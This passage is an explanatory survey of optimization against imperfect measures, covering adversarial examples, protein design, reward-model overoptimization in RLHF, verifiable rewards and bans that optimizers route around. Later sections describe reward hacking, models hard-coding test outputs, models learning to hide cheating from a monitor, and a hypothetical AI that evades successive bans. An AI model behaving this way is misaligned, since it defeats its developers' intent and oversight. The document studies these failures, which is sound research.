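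Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks came close to this relationship. In one test, a network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture. A search found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were about 31 away. A search for any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, so the error rate for one class isn't enough to work out the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

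On this account, errors are common at the distance the noise moves an input, and search finds the nearest one. Testing with small random changes would still miss these errors, because almost none of those changes point toward one.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Suppose a faint texture that people can't see occurs in most pictures of cats and few pictures of dogs. A classifier that uses the texture will be right more often, but a tiny change can add the texture to a picture of a dog and mislead the classifier. The paper calls a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, where x is a picture and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature is robustly useful only if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture.

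In one experiment, researchers took CIFAR-10 pictures, picked a random new class for each, and changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then trained a fresh network on the changed pictures with the new labels. To a person, nearly all these labels are wrong. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of unchanged test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

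The training pictures might have contained some visible features of the new class. A second version of the experiment controls for this by giving every picture in a class the same wrong label, so visible features point to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, search exposes fragile patterns that the classifier relies on even when its answers are correct. More pictures from the same source would not remove the weakness, because these patterns do predict the class. The fault resembles that of the truss without braces, since the training objective gave the classifier no reason to avoid them.

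A second classifier can help catch errors if each network has its own flaws, because the two will usually disagree when one is fooled. If both have learned the same fragile patterns, the same change can fool both. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results that suggest a mixture of individual and shared flaws. An attack designed for one CIFAR-10 network cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. The same kind of attack, designed for a separately trained copy, cut the first network's accuracy to 64.2%, about three fifths as large a drop.

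Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the feature account more broadly, arguing that if the fragile patterns were as useful as natural ones, models trained in other ways should learn well from them too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to interference between features, which occurs because networks store more features than they have separate dimensions for. They also note that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

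Errors seem to be especially widespread far from real photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with at least 90% confidence. These pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. Across 18 networks, those whose sets of such pictures had more dimensions tended to be less robust. This supports the accuracy claim, because the classifier is worst where it had no data. This doesn't mean that most random pictures fool the network, since a set can extend in nearly every direction and still fill little of the space.

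### Training against the worst change

Mądry and colleagues treat the defence as a problem of robust optimization. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to make the average loss L small. Adversarial training solves

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the maximum covers every permitted change δ to the picture x, and y is the correct class. This is the robust counterpart of ordinary training, with the permitted changes as the uncertainty set. For a linear classifier, the worst change lowers the score of the correct class by ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|, which has the same form as the safety margin in a robust linear program.

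For a deep network, it is usually impossible to compute the worst change exactly, so training uses a search to approximate it. The search starts at a random point within the size limit. At each step, it moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the loss and brings any value that has passed the limit back to it. After several steps, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed picture, then moves on to other pictures. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8.

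Adversarial training depends on how well the search used in training finds inputs that fool the network. Networks trained against a one-step attack with a large limit on perturbation size learned to resist that attack but remained defenceless against one with several steps.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a standard set of four attacks. Its results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 include:

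| Network | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row is the best result listed. The best figure on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, is 42.7%. The newest networks in these rankings date from 2024, so the figures may understate what is now possible. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that more computing power alone would slowly raise CIFAR-10 robustness towards a ceiling of about 90%, roughly the rate at which their human judges agreed with the labels.

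Robust accuracy is an estimate, and it can only be too high, because a better search may find errors that the standard attacks missed. MeanSparse scored 75.3% against the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack tailored to it reduced the figure to 73.1%, just below the leader. Another defence's score fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. Anyone who picks a defence by its score against fixed attacks is exposed to the optimizer's curse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on the higher score.

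Bunzel's main concern is how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. Of the robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, 41 could be compared with an ordinary network of the same design, and they were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unchanged pictures. Many robust networks had also trained on millions of extra synthetic pictures, so a comparison with equal data might show a larger loss.

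As in linear programming, the protection covers only the uncertainty set. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. It classified 89.3% of images correctly against their strongest attack within that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the limit was slightly larger. Some decline is unavoidable, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

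Measuring the change differently can also expose weaknesses. When Mądry and colleagues limited the overall distance instead of the change to each pixel, the same network seemed to hold up well. In 2018 Lukas Schott and colleagues tried other attacks and found it highly vulnerable to changes limited in this way, so the first search had probably missed them. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the leaderboard under three measures of size and reports finding worst-case failures that a single measure had missed. The protection also doesn't always carry over to changes that occur without an attacker. In Ford and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network classified 55% of pictures correctly after a severe change in contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

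### Designs that only look good

The same errors appear when nobody is attacking anything. Engineers and biologists often train a model to predict how well a design will work, then search for the design with the highest prediction. (Developers of language models do something similar with reward models.) Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Starting from a known design x, the search repeatedly takes a step

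x ← x + η ∇ₓ f̂(x),

where f̂ is the learned prediction and η is the step size. Apart from the missing size limit, this is nearly the same calculation that produces an adversarial example. If valid designs occupy only a thin part of the space, most directions lead away from them, and the search follows whichever the model overrates.

Proteins designed by searching against a learned model can fail almost completely when they are made in the laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and AlphaFold2 is a network that predicts this shape from the sequence and gives a confidence score. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky and colleagues (2022) started with random sequences and changed them step by step until AlphaFold2 predicted a well-defined structure with high confidence. They selected 150 designs that scored above 0.7 on two confidence measures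 and tried to produce them in bacteria. Virtually none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. None of the few that were at least slightly soluble passed both tests for the intended structure.

Wicky and colleagues suspected that their search had produced adversarial sequences. They kept the predicted shapes, discarded the sequences, and used a second network, ProteinMPNN, to propose 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape. They checked the new sequences with AlphaFold2. Dauparas and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* that 73 of 96 redesigned proteins were soluble, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre.

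A favorable AlphaFold2 prediction was therefore much more informative for sequences that came from elsewhere than for those optimized to produce one. This is good evidence of a selection effect, but ProteinMPNN was trained on real proteins, so its sequences might have dissolved well whatever AlphaFold2 predicted.

Wicky and colleagues also point out that the redesign needed only dozens of AlphaFold2 evaluations per shape, while the original search used hundreds. That difference alone probably explains little, because if the errors were independent and normal, the most favourable of 50 would average 2.2 standard deviations and the most favourable of 500 about 3.0. A step-by-step search is more dangerous than this calculation suggests, because it builds each new sequence on the favourable errors it has already found.

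Redesign can take several attempts. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, neither a sequence optimized in the same way nor its first two redesigns produced readily detectable protein, but six of eight later redesigns did. Sometimes the shape itself may be impossible. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* describes one family of designs that failed in the laboratory despite high AlphaFold2 confidence. The search had settled on some of them within five rounds, much faster than for other families, which may have been a sign that it had found an easy way to raise the score.

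The remedy that Trabucco and colleagues propose is to make the predictor conservative. During training, they run 50 steps of the search on the current model to find designs that it may be overrating. They then minimize

½ · average squared error on the data + α · (average prediction on the search's designs − average prediction on the data).

The second part lowers predictions where the search goes and raises them on the measured designs. To see its effect, suppose the model could take any value at each design and the search always visited the same places. If D(x) is the share of the data at design x, μ(x) is the share of the search's designs there, and f(x) is the true value, the best prediction is

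f̂(x) = f(x) − α ( μ(x)/D(x) − 1 ).

A type of design that makes up 1% of the data but 10% of the search's results loses 9α, while one that makes up 20% of the data and 10% of the results gains 0.5α. The penalty is largest for designs that the search produces often but that have few measurements, much like the margin from disagreement between several cost critics.

After training, the search again takes 50 steps, so that it stays roughly where the model was trained to predict conservatively. Across seven tasks, including protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials, the method was best on four and did 1.16 times as well overall as the best earlier method. If α is too small, the model still overestimates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search stays among the known ones. Without new measurements, the method also can't distinguish an overestimated design from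 an unfamiliar one that would have worked.

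## Language models trained within a KL budget

Biologists who searched for sequences that AlphaFold2 rated highly got proteins that failed in the laboratory. Developers of language models similarly optimize against a learned score, but they usually limit how far training can move the model from one that already writes sensible answers.

### Turning human judgements into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model already trained to imitate good answers. This model is a policy π₀, which assigns a probability π₀(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one in each pair.

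Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score r(x, y). They usually assume that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

A lead of one point means that 73% of people would prefer answer a, and a lead of three points means that 95% would. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

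Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that its answers score higher. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and the new policy's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For one prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The KL divergence of the new policy from the starting policy is zero if nothing has changed. If every answer the new policy gives is ten times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

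Developers can also require that the divergence stay below a budget K. They adjust β by the Lagrangian method to keep to the budget, and the final value of β is the budget's shadow price.

### The best policy for a given budget

The best policy has a simple form. For one prompt, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

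β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The best policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). With β = 0.5, an extra point of reward makes an answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely relative to the others.

If the starting model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this reweighting raises the average score by σ²/β and costs σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

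gain = σ √(2 KL).

Two nats raise the average score by two standard deviations, but a gain of four takes eight nats.

Best-of-n sampling gets almost the same result without any training. It draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. To find its divergence, let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n uⁿ⁻¹. If there are no ties, the divergence is

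∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

When scores are normally distributed, sampling 16 responses and keeping the best gives a policy whose KL divergence from the original is ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats. Its average score is 1.77 standard deviations above the original mean, while the best possible policy at the same divergence averages 1.92.

### What the budget stands for

Developers can measure the KL divergence without a learned judge. The trained model and the reference model each assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), so developers can add up the differences in log-probability over an answer and average the totals over a sample of answers. The size of a change to a picture can also be measured without a learned judge. The reward, which is part of the objective, is uncertain.

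The budget also stands in for the constraint that the policy stay where the reward model is accurate, which nobody can check directly. The reward model was trained on the starting model's answers, so it should be most reliable for similar ones. But KL divergence is a crude measure of that similarity. If the starting model opened one answer in 10,000 with a particular greeting, a model that always used that greeting would be 9.2 nats away, though the reward model might score its answers just as accurately. A shift towards flattering the reader could exploit an error in the reward model at a much smaller KL divergence.

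Training uses the whole KL budget as long as the score keeps rising, so the constraint is normally active. Whether this does harm depends on whether the true quality of the answers is still rising at the KL limit.

### Where true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

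The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which gold reward peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and gold reward falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more optimization before gold reward starts to fall. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to 20 nats.

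Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in their setting. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a budget that suits one method may not suit the other.

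Selection alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. If quality and the reward model's error are independent and normal, the expected quality of an answer rises in proportion to its score, with slope

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, half of every increase in the score is real, so choosing answers with higher scores still leads to better answers, though by less than the scores suggest. For quality to fall, there must be another cause, such as larger errors for bad answers than for good ones, or a pattern that stops holding. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to prefer length, and the policy will then write answers that are far too long. They attribute most of the fall to failures of this kind on unfamiliar answers, which supports the accuracy claim.

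### More recent measurements

The 2022 experiments left open how large the budget should be for a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

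σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this bound when there are enough of them. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats.

They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak rewards, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two logarithmic forms, but √(log M) had a clearer advantage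 for the larger proxies. The peaks are what a developer could achieve by knowing when to stop, which in practice requires some measure of true quality.

The proof also shows that overoptimization would be impossible if the reward model gave each answer its expected true reward given all the comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues' proxy does. Expected proxy reward and expected true reward are then equal for every policy, so too large a budget doesn't help but doesn't lower expected true reward either. This is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy applied to answers. Since gold reward does fall in experiments, real reward models must fall short of this ideal.

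No single KL budget suits every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared models of three sizes trained with an objective that doesn't penalize distance from the starting model. Two drifted steadily from the starting model without immediately collapsing, while the middle-sized one overoptimized severely at a similar KL divergence. Training was stable with a well-tuned KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same distance, but that result may not hold for other models or training methods.

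### Rare answers with enormous scores

The proxy reward can rise a lot even within a small KL budget. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. Scores above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Now let a new policy raise this probability to 10⁻⁵ and otherwise stay the same. Even if all these answers score only just above a million, the average score rises by 10. The KL divergence is about

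10⁻⁵ log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) − 10⁻⁵ = 0.00015 nats.

If the policy moves probability c/t to scores above a threshold t, the average score rises by about c or more, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. So a policy can reach any average score within any KL budget, however small.

This does not work with lighter tails. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ, moving the same probability to scores of a million would take a KL divergence of 10 nats instead of 0.00015.

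The enormous scores are not evidence of quality. If quality has light tails, a policy this close to the starting model must have nearly the same average quality. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic because the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high while the answers are no better than before. In the example, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are as good as before, and the harm depends on what the remaining one contains.

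Training may also never find such answers. Training uses answers that the current policy produces, and one that the policy produces once in 10¹² attempts won't come up. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence grow during training. But their theorem rules out a general guarantee from the KL penalty.

The opposite result holds if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality also has no upper limit, the average quality of the best policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens. If the errors are normal, a fixed share of every gain is real.

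Independence matters here, and unbiased errors aren't enough. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a middling answer with a lucky error than from an excellent one. As the required score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it settles at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among middling answers the better ones need less luck.)

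To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with high rewards. A policy that output the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

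This suggests that the reward models' errors are light-tailed, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to rule out large errors that occur once in a billion answers, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. If the errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, so that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse.

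### Caution about the reward

The remedies differ in how well researchers have tested them. Ensembles and KL penalties clearly help in experiments that measure the rise and fall of gold reward. Chi-squared penalties have stronger theoretical support, but their measured advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty is small. In nearly all these tests, another model judged the answers, so the results don't directly show how people would rate them.

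An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two apply a margin where the models disagree, like the cautious estimate from several cost critics. Neither overoptimized with best-of-n, even when n was as high as 12,500. The plain average did overoptimize when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization, but preventing it entirely also required a small KL penalty.

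Running several full reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead attached three output layers to one shared network and achieved about the same gold reward as with three full models. Like the cost critics, the models in either kind of ensemble can still share errors. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) but do not eliminate it.

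*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) takes a more direct approach, training the reward model to fit the human comparisons while giving low scores to the answers that a search against it would select. The resulting model is similar to the conservative predictor that Trabucco and colleagues trained for proteins and other designs.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that aggressively optimizing an imperfect proxy at high KL budgets inevitably harms true quality. The ensemble results suggest that this claim is too strong, at least up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats).

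### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

The heavy-tailed example works because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of the change in an answer's probability. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1,

counts the ratio itself. When a policy raises the probability of some answers from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵, the ratio is ten million. The change adds 0.00015 to the KL divergence but 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

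Chi-squared divergence also limits how much the reward model's errors can inflate the policy's average score. If the errors have standard deviation s on the starting model's answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that their average can rise by at most s√χ² under the new policy. With s = 0.5 and χ² = 4, the limit is one point. The bound holds even if the errors aren't normal or depend on quality, but it requires a finite standard deviation, which some heavy-tailed errors lack.

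Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this into a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and measure every gain in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ.

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and χ² = 4, a policy that raises the proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations must raise the true reward by at least 0.375. A proxy gain of less than 1.2 does not guarantee any increase in the true reward. To apply this bound, a developer has to know the correlation, which requires some reliable judgements.

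In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward:

| Training | True reward (median of five runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Each penalty prevented a large loss, and the difference between them is smaller than the spread of the KL runs. The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which a developer without the true reward would have to guess. Chi-squared penalties tended to work well over a wider range of strengths than KL penalties.

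*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to give the reward, r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, so it can fit a policy directly to the human comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper's variant, χPO, replaces log z in this formula with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π₀(y).

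A simplified version of their example shows the difference. The starting model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. One time in 200, it gives a strange answer that is worth 0 and never appears in the comparisons. All other answers are worth 0. The learned reward is correct for every answer except the strange one, which it puts at 1. With β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the strange answer 99.5% of the time. The χPO formula gives it about 5% of the time and the decent answer nearly 95%.

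They then trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize posts from the website Reddit, and used GPT-4o to judge how often its summaries beat a baseline:

| Penalty strength β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

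The first row uses a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within measurement error. χPO does better when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long, partly because the same β keeps it closer to the starting model, as Huang and colleagues also measured. Overall, χPO is much less sensitive to bad settings than DPO, but not clearly better with good ones.

The form of the penalty matters more for agents that take many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetic patients, with a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the starting policy's, but the patient's blood sugar can gradually drift far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the divergence between actions did not improve on the starting policy. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence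 between the states and actions that the two policies reach improved the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but may not be for a language model that works through a long task.

### Stopping early and setting explicit limits

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. It did as well as a KL penalty in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but developers have to know when to stop. They can't tell from the proxy reward, which keeps rising after true quality starts to fall. They can use periodic human ratings if they keep them out of training, though noise in the ratings may make the peak in quality hard to find.

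In a softer version of best-of-n sampling, a developer can choose among the n answers at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring answer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that when the reward model is wrong, some intermediate strength of preference for high-scoring answers gives the best guarantee. Ordinary best-of-n is better when the reward model is accurate.

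Developers can also extend the useful range by retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance d into k such rounds adds b d log k to the final gold reward. They did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

Another approach limits the proxy reward itself. Moskovitz et al., in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied systems that combine several reward models, each useful only up to a threshold score. They treat these thresholds as constraints and use Lagrange multipliers to set each model's weight during training. Correlations between the reward models strongly affect the thresholds.

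*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) sets a limit for a single reward model by training several policies without a KL penalty, comparing their proxy and gold rewards, and choosing the most conservative of the points where the gold reward peaks. This again requires a source of true reward. The limit is also an estimate, and a policy that reaches the same score in a different way may already have passed its own peak in gold reward.

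Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes closest to the haulier's problem. People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then use the Lagrangian method to maximize average reward subject to a limit on average cost. Because the constraint is learned, the policy can gain from harm that the cost model underestimates, as it can with cost critics. Measuring the policy's cost more often with the same cost model doesn't correct this. The limit also applies only to the average, so a policy can meet it despite a few serious failures, as the warehouse robot could.

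### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies such rewards, which are 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. A common training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps.

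The original version of GRPO also has a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, but practice varied in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 DAPO recipe, from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it began. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) also states its objective without the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps it, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a weak one, with a strength of 0.001, in a test on school mathematics problems.

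Dropping the penalty makes sense if the checker is reliable. A reward of 0 or 1 has no extreme values, so the heavy-tail problem can't arise, and an exact checker has no errors to exploit. A KL budget can also limit success on hard problems. If the starting model solves a problem with probability q, a policy that always solves it must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/q) nats from the starting model. If q is 0.001, that is 6.9 nats, and a budget of 2 nats would cap the success rate at about 39%.

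A KL penalty can also keep training stable. In some tests in *Target Policy Optimization*, where models learned from scratch and received a reward only at the end of a task, GRPO without a KL penalty made more errors as training went on. The penalty limited how far the model moved from the policy that had produced the latest batch of answers, much like the step limit in Constrained Policy Optimization. A developer can therefore restrict each update and still let the model move far from its starting point over a whole run.

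A checker rarely covers everything the developer wants. It can confirm that a program passes ten tests, but not that it works on every input. A model that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs gets the full reward, and without a KL penalty nothing in the objective discourages this unusual behaviour. More varied tests, including some kept out of training, make such shortcuts harder to learn and easier to find. Developers can also use a monitor to look for cheating, but penalizing what it detects can teach the model to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

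## Forbidding actions and limiting optimization in stronger agents

Developers who find a model passing tests by recognizing the test cases can forbid this, for example by penalizing programs that contain the expected outputs, but the model can still earn full marks with a program that works only for inputs resembling the tests. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, expect this problem to get worse as systems become more capable.

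### The nearest option that a ban misses

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, argues that when designers penalize an optimizer's highest-ranked option, the optimizer may switch to the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover.

The entry's example is a hypothetical AI that maximizes human happiness, defined by the state of people's brains. At first, its best available plans are harmless, such as telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. Then its programmers make it more capable, and it gains the option of giving people heroin. They notice this plan and subtract 100 points whenever the AI gives people heroin. The next plan uses cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official list, and the AI plans to invent a new one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to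 do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After a penalty on persuading people to use drugs, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. This seems to solve the problem until a further gain in capability adds the option of altering brains to produce their own opiates.

Suppose the heroin plan scores 100 points, its closest substitute 99 and the best harmless plan 10. If heroin is banned, the optimizer switches to the substitute and loses only one point. It chooses the harmless plan only if the bans cover every harmful plan that scores above 10, so if they cover 98 of a hundred such plans, it still chooses a harmful one. The planner who faced a hundred bad plans had a similar problem, except that which plans passed the check depended on luck rather than on the wording of a ban.

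If a new ban hardly lowers the best attainable score, that is therefore a useful warning sign, because the optimizer may have found a close substitute for the banned plan. It may instead have found a harmless plan that scores nearly as well, so somebody still has to check the new plan.

The argument rests on three premises:

- The system chooses actions for their consequences, so whatever made X attractive also makes similar options attractive.
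- The designers face too many options to list every harmful one.
- The designers can't state exactly what they want. If they could, they would make that the objective and wouldn't need bans.

In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square has no loopholes, because there are only nine squares. Chess has too many positions to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to patch its objective.

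How well a ban works depends on what else the optimizer can do. The ban on short sales that Jagannathan and Ma tested had no loopholes, because their optimizer could choose only the portfolio weights, and there is no ambiguity about whether a weight is negative. A real fund manager under the same ban could still bet against a stock by buying options that pay out when it falls.

Arbital points out that people often respond to laws in this way, replacing a newly banned practice with one that barely complies with the letter of the law. It recommends letting an AI act only within categories of plans that its designers have approved, instead of allowing everything they haven't banned. This restriction also excludes good plans that nobody thought of.

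### Why the best-scoring plan may be extreme

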